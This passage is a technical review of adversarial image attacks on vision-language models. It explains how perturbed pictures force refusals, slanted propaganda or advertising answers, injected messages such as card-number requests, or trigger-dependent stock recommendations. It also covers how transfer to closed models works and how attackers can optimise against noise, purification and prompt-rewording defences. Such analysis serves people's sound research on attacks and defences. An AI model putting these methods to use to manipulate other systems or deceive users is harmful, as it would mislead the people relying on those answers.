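Feature-level losses make a model answer wrongly without controlling what it says, which is enough for only some attackers. The attacker's goal determines how the model must respond to an unanticipated question for the attack to succeed. The table lists four goals, from least to most demanding, with invented answers about the red bus photograph.

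| Goal | Answer to "What colour is the bus?" | Requirement for an unseen question |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | "Blue" | The answer is wrong in some way |
| One fixed answer | "Unknown" | The answer is the same as for every other question |
| A slanted answer | "A wonderful bright red" | The answer fits the question and carries the slant |
| Failure on some questions only | "Red", but "Unknown" if the user asks where the bus is | The attack works or stays inactive, depending on the question |

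An attacker who wants wrong answers can accept a different wrong answer to each question. If the goal is one fixed answer to every question, the ideal image makes the model ignore the text, so the same override works for all questions. If the goal is to slant the answers, the model must still process the question. If the goal is to make the model fail only on certain questions, the question must also determine whether the attack takes effect.

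A targeted attack has a more demanding goal than an untargeted one, but it can succeed more often. In Luo and colleagues' tests with ten shadow prompts, the targeted attack succeeded on more of the general questions than the untargeted one. Bai and colleagues found that an untargeted version of their method converged about 20 times faster but scored 89.1%, compared with 92.5% for the targeted version. A target probably helps because the attack can push the answers to every question in the same direction. An attacker who only wants wrong answers may therefore do better by aiming for one particular wrong answer.

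### One set of answers, four success rates

Reported rates also depend on how researchers define success. In this invented example, the attacker's target is "Sorry, I can't help with that", and all five clean answers are correct.

| Question | Clean answer | Answer after attack | Exact match | Any change | Refusal | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | Red | Sorry, I can't help with that | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
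| How many people are there? | Three | I'm unable to discuss this image | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| What is behind the bus? | Station | Train station | No | Yes | No | 100 |
| Is it daytime? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 100 |
| What is beside the bus? | Bicycle | Horse | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Result | | | 20% | 80% | 40% | 40 |

The same five answers can be scored as an attack success rate of 20%, 40% or 80%, or as a 60-point drop in VQA score. The VQA figure assumes that enough of the ten human annotators also answered "train station" for that answer to keep full marks.

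Exact match misses the refusal in the second row because its wording differs. Counting any change in the answer also counts the harmless rewording in the third row. Using a model to judge refusals, as in Shao and colleagues' tests of ImageProtector, counts both refusals but not the horse answer. The VQA score detects the horse answer but can't distinguish it from a refusal.

None of these measures is enough for the two most demanding goals. An attacker who wants a positive slant gains nothing from "horse", even though it counts as a change. A photo owner who wants to hide only the number of people would consider the refusal in the first row a failure.

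### Changed answers and delivered messages

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, score each answer twice, once for how far it departs from the clean answer and once for whether it contains anything from the attacker's message. Their seven messages include "tell me your card number" and "the election was rigged and stolen". The attack has two stages:

1. Optimise an abstract image to produce the message, drawing one of 60 questions at random for each of 2,000 steps and adding up the losses of two, three or four VLMs.
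2. Feed that image to AnyAttack, an existing pretrained network, which turns it into faint noise. Add the noise to an ordinary picture within a budget of 16/255.

Liu and Lao used seven pictures and asked 15 questions about each, which gave 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked answers.

| Measure | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording clearly different, according to a text-comparison program | 66.4% |
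| Substantial or complete change, according to a language-model judge | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the message | 0.756% |
| The message or a close variant | 0.287% |
| The message, word for word or nearly | 0.030% |

The 0.756% figure represents 50 pairs, and the 0.030% figure represents two. Even the 50 include very loose matches, such as a description containing the word "PRESIDENT" when the message was about the election. Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and delivery as roughly 90-fold, but they compare the text program's count with the judge's. Using the judge for both gives a gap of about 62-fold, which is still very large.

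The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Lao checked it by having Claude Opus 4.7 label 110 pairs, though parts of the paper refer to this labeller as human. DeepSeek missed some of the weaker matches in that sample, but even if it missed half of all matches, the true delivery rate would be only about 1.5%.

The 66.4% is an average over models with very different results. Answers changed on 98.6% to 100% of pairs for three of the models, and on none of the 2,205 pairs for BLIP-2. Excluding BLIP-2, 99.5% of answers changed and 1.1% contained anything related to the message.

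Luo and colleagues, who got BLIP-2 to answer properly, made it say "unknown" on 71% of prompts. Liu and Lao, working within the same budget, call BLIP-2 immune and suggest that its Q-Former filters out the perturbation. But they note in an appendix that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and altered pictures, so their test can't show whether the perturbation affects a model that is using the picture.

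VisInject tests its attack on 15 of the 60 questions used in optimisation, taking the first five from each of three groups of 20. It therefore doesn't measure cross-prompt transfer, and its low delivery rate can't be due to unseen questions.

The second stage is a more likely cause. The first stage optimises an image that no user ever sees, and AnyAttack has no mechanism for preserving a particular sentence. Liu and Lao also partly blame the second stage. They propose giving the first-stage image directly to BLIP-2, and doing the same with the other three models would show where the message gets lost. Until then, the 0.756% result applies only to this two-stage attack, not to methods such as ImageProtector, which optimise the final picture directly.

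The few successes depended on the question and the picture. Both word-for-word matches came from a screenshot of computer code, where the model was asked to extract all the text and "transcribed" the attacker's web address. A scanned bill had the highest rate of related content, 1.38%, and a screenshot of a chat had none. Seven pictures are too few to establish a pattern, but an inserted address fits more naturally in a transcription than in an answer about a dog.

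### A fixed answer without a list

An attacker who wants one fixed answer can try to reduce the question's influence on the reply instead of covering more questions. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called Attention Hijacking. As a language model writes each token of its reply, attention scores determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token. In InternVL-2.5, they found that images optimised on one question worked with a new question when the reply still drew mainly on the image, and that in failed attacks it no longer did.

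They therefore add a penalty to the usual loss for every layer, attention head and token of the target reply:

max(0, r − a/b)²

Here a is the average attention to the image tokens, b is the average attention to the text tokens, and r is the ratio a/b the attacker wants. If r is 2 and a/b is 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. Once a/b reaches 2, the penalty is zero.

The table adds its results to the earlier ones for projected gradient descent (PGD), which also optimised each image on a single question.

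| Model | Similar questions, PGD | Similar questions, Attention Hijacking | Unrelated questions, PGD | Unrelated questions, Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.520 | 0.860 | 0.238 | 0.674 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.341 | 0.971 | 0.035 | 0.957 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.122 | 0.790 | 0.016 | 0.662 |

Part of the improvement comes from better optimisation. Attention Hijacking also shrinks the step size over time, and on Qwen2.5-VL it raised success on the original question from 0.268 to 0.880. On InternVL-2.5, however, both methods succeeded on more than 92% of the original questions, so the large difference on other questions must come from transfer.

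On that model, one question was enough to make a fixed answer work in almost every test case. The same approach would probably hurt an attacker who wants slanted or selective answers, because both require the model to pay attention to the question.

### Answers that fit the question but carry a slant

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind QAVA) studies attackers who want to spread propaganda or advertising. A user who asks about a share-price chart and gets an irrelevant answer will notice that something is wrong. The attack therefore succeeds only if the answer responds properly to the question and has the property the attacker chose, such as a positive tone.

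The altered image can be treated as a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that steers a language model as a written instruction would. An attacker normally can't insert vectors into someone else's conversation, but can shape an image's visual tokens by changing its pixels.

For each of 15 photographs, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and answered each one with the chosen slant. Zhang and colleagues optimised the image on 40 of the questions and tested it on the other 60. The loss is the familiar average, except that the target reply is different for each question:

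(1/40) · [ L(x + δ, q₁, y₁) + … + L(x + δ, q₄₀, y₄₀) ]

where yᵢ is the slanted answer to question qᵢ. No single sentence would give a low loss on all 40 questions. What the answers share is the slant, so the optimisation favours an image that adds the slant and leaves the model to answer the question itself.

The table gives the share of answers with the chosen property, first for the clean image and then for the altered one.

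| Property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Negative tone | 0.16 → 0.33 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| Written in Spanish | 0.00 → 0.80 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.37 |
| Republican bias | 0.00 → 0.45 | 0.00 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.27 |
| Advertisement | 0.00 → 0.51 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.49 |
| Attacker's link | 0.00 → 0.22 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.00 → 0.31 |

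These rates are well below ImageProtector's 0.86 for refusals, even though the budget of 32/255 is four times as large. The models and measures differ, but the results suggest that a slant is harder to produce than a refusal. With a budget of 16/255, the rate of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 fell from 0.44 to 0.26. It's unclear how much effect remains, because the paper gives the rate for clean images as 0.18 in one table and 0.08 in another.

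The altered images were less effective than written instructions for some of the twelve properties tested, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as about as effective for all twelve. A written request for a positive tone worked 68% of the time on LLaVA, compared with 41% for the image. In other cases the image did better. LLaVA answered in Spanish only 1% of the time when told to, but 21% of the time with the altered image. Two other properties, English and formal language, already appeared in almost all responses before the attack.

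ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, compared with 0% for images made with an earlier jailbreaking method that optimises towards fixed harmful texts. The paper reports relevance and slant separately, although the attacker needs both in the same answer. If a share a of the answers has the slant and a share b is relevant, the share with both is at least a + b − 1. For advertisements on InstructBLIP, that is at least 0.49 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.46, close to the 0.49 that had the slant, so reporting the two separately makes little difference.

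However, relevance is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since a wrong answer can still be relevant. When asked whether the correct label described the picture, InstructBLIP answered yes for 93% of clean images but only 83% of altered ones.

The 60 test questions were new to the attack, so they test cross-prompt transfer, which VisInject's test does not. But ChatGPT wrote them in the same way as the 40 used in optimisation, and real users may ask about other things. Success rates on those 40 would show whether a rate such as 0.44 reflects poor transfer or an attack that is weak even on the questions used to optimise it.

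### Failing on some questions only

Selective attacks must include the text in the optimisation again. "How old is this woman?" and "Is there a woman?" depend on many of the same pixels, and LLaVA's visual tokens are the same for both. A feature-level loss can measure how much those tokens change, but not whether the change blocks one answer and preserves the other. That depends on how the language model combines the tokens with each question, so the attacker has to run the model on both questions it should block and questions it should leave alone.

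An exception is a private detail that has its own part of the picture, such as a credit card number. The owner could, without prompts, push the image's features towards those of a copy with the number blacked out. But posting the blacked-out copy would be simpler and more reliable.

Bai and colleagues' method, ProAda, is the one that blocked 93.0% of privacy questions on BLIP-2 and kept 92.4% of harmless answers essentially intact. It repeats these steps:

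1. Draw a privacy question and move the pixels one step towards the reply "Unknown".
2. At every fifth step, also shift the question's embeddings to make that reply less likely, as CroPA does. Keep the shift only if a simple classifier still labels the result a privacy question.
3. At every ninth step, draw a harmless question and move the pixels towards the model's original answer to it.
4. Project the perturbation back into the budget.

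Without the classifier, a shifted privacy question could become harmless, and the image would be trained to block it anyway. The image trained without the classifier blocked 71.5% of privacy questions and kept 61.7% of harmless answers. The comparable version with the classifier, which gave both kinds of question equal weight, blocked 80.6% and kept 95.5%.

Without the embedding shifts, the two rates were 65.0% and 89.1%. These figures are less certain because the paper reports the same pair for a different experiment, in which the target reply was "maybe".

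Methods that transfer well across prompts can be a poor starting point for a selective attack. When Bai and colleagues ran CroPA on privacy questions alone, it blocked 91.3% of them but kept only 55.3% of harmless answers. Multi-P, which blocked slightly fewer privacy questions, kept 82.0%. This fits the view that CroPA makes an image less sensitive to wording, which is a drawback when the attack's effect should depend on the wording.

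ProAda used 20% of the privacy questions and 5% of the harmless ones in optimisation, then tested the images on all the questions. This overlap can't explain much of the result. Even if the attack succeeded on every question used in optimisation, it must have succeeded on about 91% of the remaining privacy questions and 92% of the remaining harmless ones, assuming the overlap was similar for each picture.

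The two rates don't stay above 90% in every setting. On LLaVA, ProAda blocked 98.3% of privacy questions but kept only 77.6% of harmless answers. The rates also depend on the target reply. With "I am sorry", both rates on BLIP-2 were above 97%, but with "metaphor" they were 35.5% and 80.0%.

A selective attack has two coverage problems because it may fail to block an unseen privacy question or may block an unseen harmless one. The hardest cases are near the boundary between the two kinds of question, which is blurred in Bai and colleagues' own lists. "How many people's faces are visible in this image?" is on the privacy list, while "How many people are captured in the image?" is on the harmless one. The harmless list also includes a question about the picture's "socioeconomic context", which the owner of a family photo might well want to block. Average rates over the two lists don't show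 how the attack handles borderline questions like these.

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, aim for an image that leaves almost every answer normal and changes the model's answers on only one topic. A user might ask where a landmark is and chat about other things for a while. If the user then asks which stock to buy, the model recommends one the attacker chose.

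The objective again needs examples of both normal and triggered behaviour. One part rewards a normal answer to an opening question, such as a request for a caption. The other rewards the attacker's message when the trigger question comes after a conversation, whose length the attacker varies during optimisation. Without the first part, the model might reply to everything with the attacker's message, which would make the user suspicious.

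Schlarmann and Hein count an attack as successful only if the message appears on the trigger topic and in none of the earlier replies. This measure becomes stricter as the conversation grows. If each unrelated reply had a 2% chance of containing the message, only about 60% of conversations would have no leak in 25 such replies. They optimised on conversations of up to eight turns and tested on conversations of up to 27. The tests included new unrelated questions and rewordings of the trigger. They report that the attack can still work after more than 25 unrelated turns. Their keyword search detects leaked messages, but not other errors that the perturbation might cause in earlier answers.

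## Do these attacks survive unfamiliar models and defences?

Most of the success rates so far are from attacks where the attacker had the target model's weights and the image reached the model unaltered. A planted image may instead pass through a filter that changes its pixels, then reach a model the attacker never tested. Luo and colleagues tried CroPA's images on a second model, so that both the prompt and the model were unfamiliar, with "unknown" again as the target output.

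| Kind of prompt | Made and tested on BLIP-2 | Made on BLIP-2, tested on InstructBLIP | Made on InstructBLIP, tested on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Image-specific question | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Caption | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Overall | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The "around 10%" in Luo and colleagues' text is therefore a high estimate, and they found almost no transfer between models with clearly different architectures. The little transfer that occurs comes mostly from classification prompts. A weakened perturbation may still produce "unknown" there because it is a more natural reply to a request for a label than to a yes/no question, and many of the general questions ask whether something is visible.

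### The same encoder, but a different goal

QAVA, which attacks the Q-Former's output, had very different results on the same two models. Zhang and colleagues optimised it with ten random questions and measured the VQA score, where lower means a stronger attack.

| Perturbation made on | Score on BLIP-2 (OPT-2.7B) | Score on InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 45.64 | 78.00 |
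| BLIP-2 (OPT-2.7B) | 19.15 | 44.93 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 20.15 | 44.85 |

An attacker with access only to BLIP-2 did as much damage to InstructBLIP as one with access to InstructBLIP itself. Luo and colleagues used these versions of the two models, with the same language models.

Both models use the same vision encoder, so a perturbation that corrupts the encoder's features affects both. This also supports the earlier suggestion that QAVA does most of its damage in the encoder, although InstructBLIP's Q-Former is derived from BLIP-2's and may share some of its weaknesses.

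A shared encoder can't be the whole explanation, because CroPA's images had the same advantage and still failed. The attacks also differ in their goals. QAVA succeeds if the answer is wrong in any way, while CroPA needs one exact word, and the features that lead OPT-2.7B to write "unknown" won't necessarily lead Vicuna-7B to do so. When Bai and colleagues moved their images from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, for example, more than half of the replies changed, but few became the target word.

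The loss probably matters too. CroPA computes its loss on the language model's output, so it can exploit quirks of that model, whereas QAVA never runs the language model. Scoring CroPA's transferred images by VQA accuracy would show how much of the gap is due to the loss and how much to the stricter definition of success.

In QAVA's transfer tests on the FlanT5-XL version of BLIP-2, the attack made on that model lowered the score to 32.28, but attacks made on each of the seven other models lowered it further, to between 22.20 and 29.07. This is surprising because an attacker with the target model's weights should do at least as well as one without them. The most likely reason is that the attack takes only 20 steps and stops well short of the best perturbation. On the FlanT5-XL version of InstructBLIP, having the weights lowered the score by a further 4 to 11 points.

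Transfer is much weaker when the encoder changes. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on four versions of InstructBLIP and tested them on MiniGPT-4, which has the same type of encoder and a Q-Former, and on LLaVA, which has a different encoder and no Q-Former. They optimised the perturbations on random questions but tested them on captioning, so the task changed too.

| Model tested | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Share of score lost |
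|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.7 | 12.9 to 18.0 | 80% to 86% |
| LLaVA | 116.9 | 79.9 to 86.5 | 26% to 32% |

On questions, LLaVA's score fell from 78.32 to between 63.86 and 68.76. It kept more than four-fifths of its score even though Zhang and colleagues used two standard methods to improve transfer. One carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and the other varies the input at random during optimisation. They nevertheless call the result good transferability.

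*Transfer Attack for Bad and Good* (2024) notes that earlier studies contradict each other, and asks whether adversarial images never transfer between VLMs or transfer only under certain conditions. The results above favour the second answer, and suggest that two of the conditions are a shared encoder and an easy attack goal.

### Covering models as well as prompts

One way to prepare for an unknown model is to optimise over several known ones. ImageProtector's full objective averages the loss over a list of models as well as a list of questions. The coverage problem then applies to models as well as prompts, and the list of models is much shorter because they must all fit in memory. Shao and colleagues' multi-model experiments cover only the four older models in their study. They left out the two newest, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, because those models needed incompatible software and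 different image sizes.

In *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a property that a perturbation should have on any model and under any prompt. They treat an altered image as a combination of a benign pattern (the original content) and an adversarial pattern. The attack should make the model's output depend more on the adversarial pattern and less on the benign one.

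They measure dependence by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. For a pattern A and an output Y it is

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) · log₂ [ p(a, y) / ( p(a) · p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and Y are independent, p(a, y) equals p(a) · p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

In an invented example, the picture shows a bus or a boat with equal probability, and the attacker independently adds pattern 1 or pattern 2, also with equal probability. The table gives the mutual information between the model's answer and the object shown, and between the answer and the pattern added.

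| Model's answer | With the picture | With the added pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Names the vehicle correctly | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "Cat" for pattern 1, "horse" for pattern 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| "Unknown" every time | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The attack moves the model from the first row towards the second. The last row is a problem for an attacker who wants a fixed reply, because an answer that never varies carries no information. Taken literally, maximising information about the adversarial pattern would therefore favour varied wrong answers over a constant "unknown". But Cai and colleagues use their information measures as constraints on an adversarial loss, which could still supply a target.

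Mutual information is hard to compute for images and text, so they estimate it. They start from the observation that the two changes in dependence go together with better transfer, which does not prove that the changes cause it. They report strong attacks on black-box models with different structures and on prompts with different meanings. But a VLM produces no output without a prompt, so the estimate has to come from a particular set of prompts and a known model. An image that hides its original content under those prompts might still reveal it under others.

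### What the 2026 studies report about closed models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports large gains over an earlier attack on three closed commercial models.

| Model | Earlier success rate | New success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |

The attack matches local regions of the altered picture with regions of a target. It averages the gradient over several views and adds targets with related meanings, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one accidental match. Averaging over views serves much the same purpose here as averaging over shadow prompts does for text.

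*Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports success against GPT-5 and Grok-4. Its method, PSI, uses a diffusion model to keep the altered image close to the distribution of natural pictures and adjusts its objective in stages so the image doesn't overfit a single stand-in target.

*Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most encoder attacks assume the target has the same encoder as the attacker's model or a similar one. It finds that such attacks transfer poorly across eight VLMs, two of them commercial. The very high rates on GPT-5 don't contradict this finding, because they come from methods designed for transfer. An encoder attack such as VEAttack therefore can't be assumed to work on a closed model.

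The gap between 30% on Claude 4.0 and 100% on GPT-5 is too large for an average over closed models to be very informative. The gap may exist because Claude's encoder resembles the attacker's open models less than GPT-5's does, but outsiders can't check this.

Claude 4.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer flagships. The rates therefore aren't evidence either way on whether current flagships are still vulnerable. They also measure transfer between models, not between prompts.

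### Noise, purification and adversarial training

A defender can also alter the image before the model processes it. Shao and colleagues tested two such defences on ImageProtector's images, along with one that changes the model. Without a defence, the refusal rate was above 0.90 and accuracy on clean images was 0.92.

| Defence | Refusal rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of 0.02 | nearly 0 | about 0.80 |
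| One step of DiffPure | below 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial training | about 0.60 | |

Gaussian noise changes every colour value by a small random amount. If 0.02 is the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change is about 5 levels out of 255, less than the 8 levels that the perturbation may use. It is surprising that so little noise is enough. Suppose a model simply added up all 150,528 colour values and refused when the total was high. A perturbation that raised every value by 8 would add about 1.2 million to the total. Random changes of 5.1 levels mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the total by

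5.1 × √150,528 ≈ 2,000

which is about 600 times less. Noise could never defeat the attack on a model like that. That it nearly eliminates ImageProtector's refusals suggests that the optimisation has found a narrow set of pixel patterns that works only if the values are almost exactly right.

Some prompt-agnostic images are less fragile. When Luo and colleagues randomly rotated images before giving them to OpenFlamingo, CroPA's success rate fell only from 0.74 to 0.70 and Multi-P's from 0.62 to 0.54, even though neither method had used rotated images during optimisation. Rotation and noise are different tests, and CroPA had twice the perturbation budget and a one-word target instead of a whole sentence. A defence that works on one attack may therefore do little against another.

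DiffPure kept slightly more accuracy than plain noise but left more refusals. It also takes longer because the defender has to run a diffusion model on every image.

A fall in refusals doesn't prove that the model has recovered, because a defence could eliminate the refusals but leave wrong answers. Only 3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers about ImageProtector's images were correct.

Even if accuracy on attacked images recovers completely, to 0.80, cleaning every image isn't always worthwhile. Let π be the share of images that someone has attacked. Cleaning costs 0.12 in accuracy on the rest and gains up to 0.77 on the attacked ones, so the two balance when

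0.12 · (1 − π) = 0.77 · π

which gives π ≈ 0.13. A service that receives one attacked image in a thousand would lose far more correct answers than it gained. It might still accept the loss if a single planted message could do serious harm.

Adversarial training instead teaches the model to answer correctly on perturbed images, but it left about 60% of the refusals in place. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying it only to the module that connects the encoder to the language model, which would take less compute because training wouldn't involve the language model. They haven't tested this.

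Their other untested suggestion is to suppress the module's output when a question has nothing to do with the image. They seem to confuse the shadow prompts with the user queries. QAVA uses irrelevant questions to make the perturbation, but the defender never sees them. The victim's question is usually about the image, so it wouldn't trigger the suppression.

### Stronger encoders

If most of the damage occurs in the encoder, the encoder is a natural place to defend. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built VLMs with different components and attacked them with full access to their weights, within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ordinary design choices hardly helped. Replacing a CLIP encoder with SigLIP, a similar encoder, raised accuracy on VQAv2 under the strongest attack from 27.6% to 30.4%. Using a larger language model raised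 accuracy on the same test from 26.7% to 33.6% but gave worse results on COCO captions. Higher image resolution had no consistent benefit.

Using two encoders didn't solve the problem either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed only the picture sent to DINOv2 and gave the other encoder the clean picture. The caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0 when the second encoder was CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 when it was SigLIP. The language model evidently doesn't learn to ignore a corrupted encoder, even when the other one has a clean picture.

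Training the encoder to resist perturbations is more promising in principle. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite RobustCLIP, a 2024 method that does this on ImageNet photographs without labels. If g is the original encoder and h the one in training, a suitable objective is

min over h of the average over x of [ max over δ of ‖h(x + δ) − g(x)‖² ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The trained encoder should give an altered picture the same features that the original encoder gave the clean one. This reverses the feature-level attack and, like that attack, needs no prompts. If no permitted perturbation can move the features by more than a small distance η, and the connector is a linear map W, then the visual tokens can move by at most η times W's largest stretching factor, whatever the user asks.

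Training can only approximate this limit, because nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly. The limit also applies only within the perturbation budget used in training, and even a small change in the visual tokens might change some answers. The 2026 evidence from PSI is discouraging, since its images reportedly work on adversarially trained VLMs as well as ordinary ones. An encoder that resists the attacks its developer trained it on may still be vulnerable to one that changes images in more natural-looking ways.

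### Rewriting the question

A defender might also exploit the attacker's ignorance of the prompt. If the image works best with particular wording, the service could change the wording before the model reads it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on LLaVA. For captions, they warned the model that the image was adversarial, warned it that the image might be, or put a random sentence or string before the request. For questions, they tried the same two warnings, a rewording and a longer version of the question.

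These changes to the prompt improved the model's performance on attacked images and added almost no overhead. For captions, suggesting that the image might be adversarial helped much more than stating that it was. For questions, the paper says in one sentence that rewording worked best, and in the next that warning of a possible perturbation did.

A random string helped about as much with captions as the better warning did, so the warning's meaning can't be the main reason it works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the model attends more closely to its inputs when they are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that they optimised the images for the original prompt, so any change to the text makes the attack less effective. The defence would then be another case of poor cross-prompt transfer.

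If so, rewriting the prompt should help least against prompt-agnostic attacks, which are designed to work with new wording. ImageProtector still caused refusals on 86% of questions about an image when the image's owner didn't know the questions in advance, and rewording such a question only replaces one unseen prompt with another.

The service could reword the question several times and compare the answers. If each rewording independently had a 14% chance of avoiding a refusal, five attempts would produce at least one answer that isn't a refusal 53% of the time. But failures on the same image are probably related, which would lower that figure, and any answer the service did get could still be wrong.

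A defender therefore shouldn't rely on the attacker not knowing the prompt. That ignorance gives some protection against images optimised on one question, and more when the attacker needs a slanted or selective answer. It gives little against an attacker who wants any wrong answer, because a feature-level loss can be computed without the text. Not knowing the model hinders attackers more, at least those who want an exact reply.

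None of these defences is as strong against someone who expects it. An attacker who knows that a service adds noise, rotates images or rewords questions can include those changes in the optimisation, by minimising

the average over qᵢ and T of L( T(x + δ), qᵢ )

where T is a randomly chosen treatment of the image and the list of questions qᵢ includes rewordings. The attacker now samples treatments as well as prompts. This makes the task harder and may require a larger budget, but the low refusal rate under noise came from images that Shao and colleagues hadn't optimised in this way, so it can't be taken as the rate against an attacker who had. Purification is more expensive to include because the attacker has to account for a diffusion model too. AntiPure, which protects photos from customisation, already reports surviving it.

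### The photo owner has the opposite problem

The defences that protect a chatbot's user from a planted adversarial image also remove the protection an owner has added to a photograph, and in the owner's case it is a stranger who applies them.

Cleaning every image is also worthwhile for a stranger who suspects that most of a person's photos are protected. Alternatively, the stranger can add noise and ask again only when the model refuses, which loses no accuracy on unprotected photos. ImageProtector makes this easy because its refusals show that the question has failed. An attack that produces plausible wrong answers gives no such signal, but the owner then has to accept that strangers may believe false things about the picture.

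Owners can prepare for noise or purification by including it in the optimisation, but they have to guess which treatment will be used, just as they have to guess the questions and the model. A slow purifier might deter someone who has millions of pictures to process, but Gaussian noise wouldn't, since it takes a fraction of a second to add, while the owner needs many minutes to make the perturbation.
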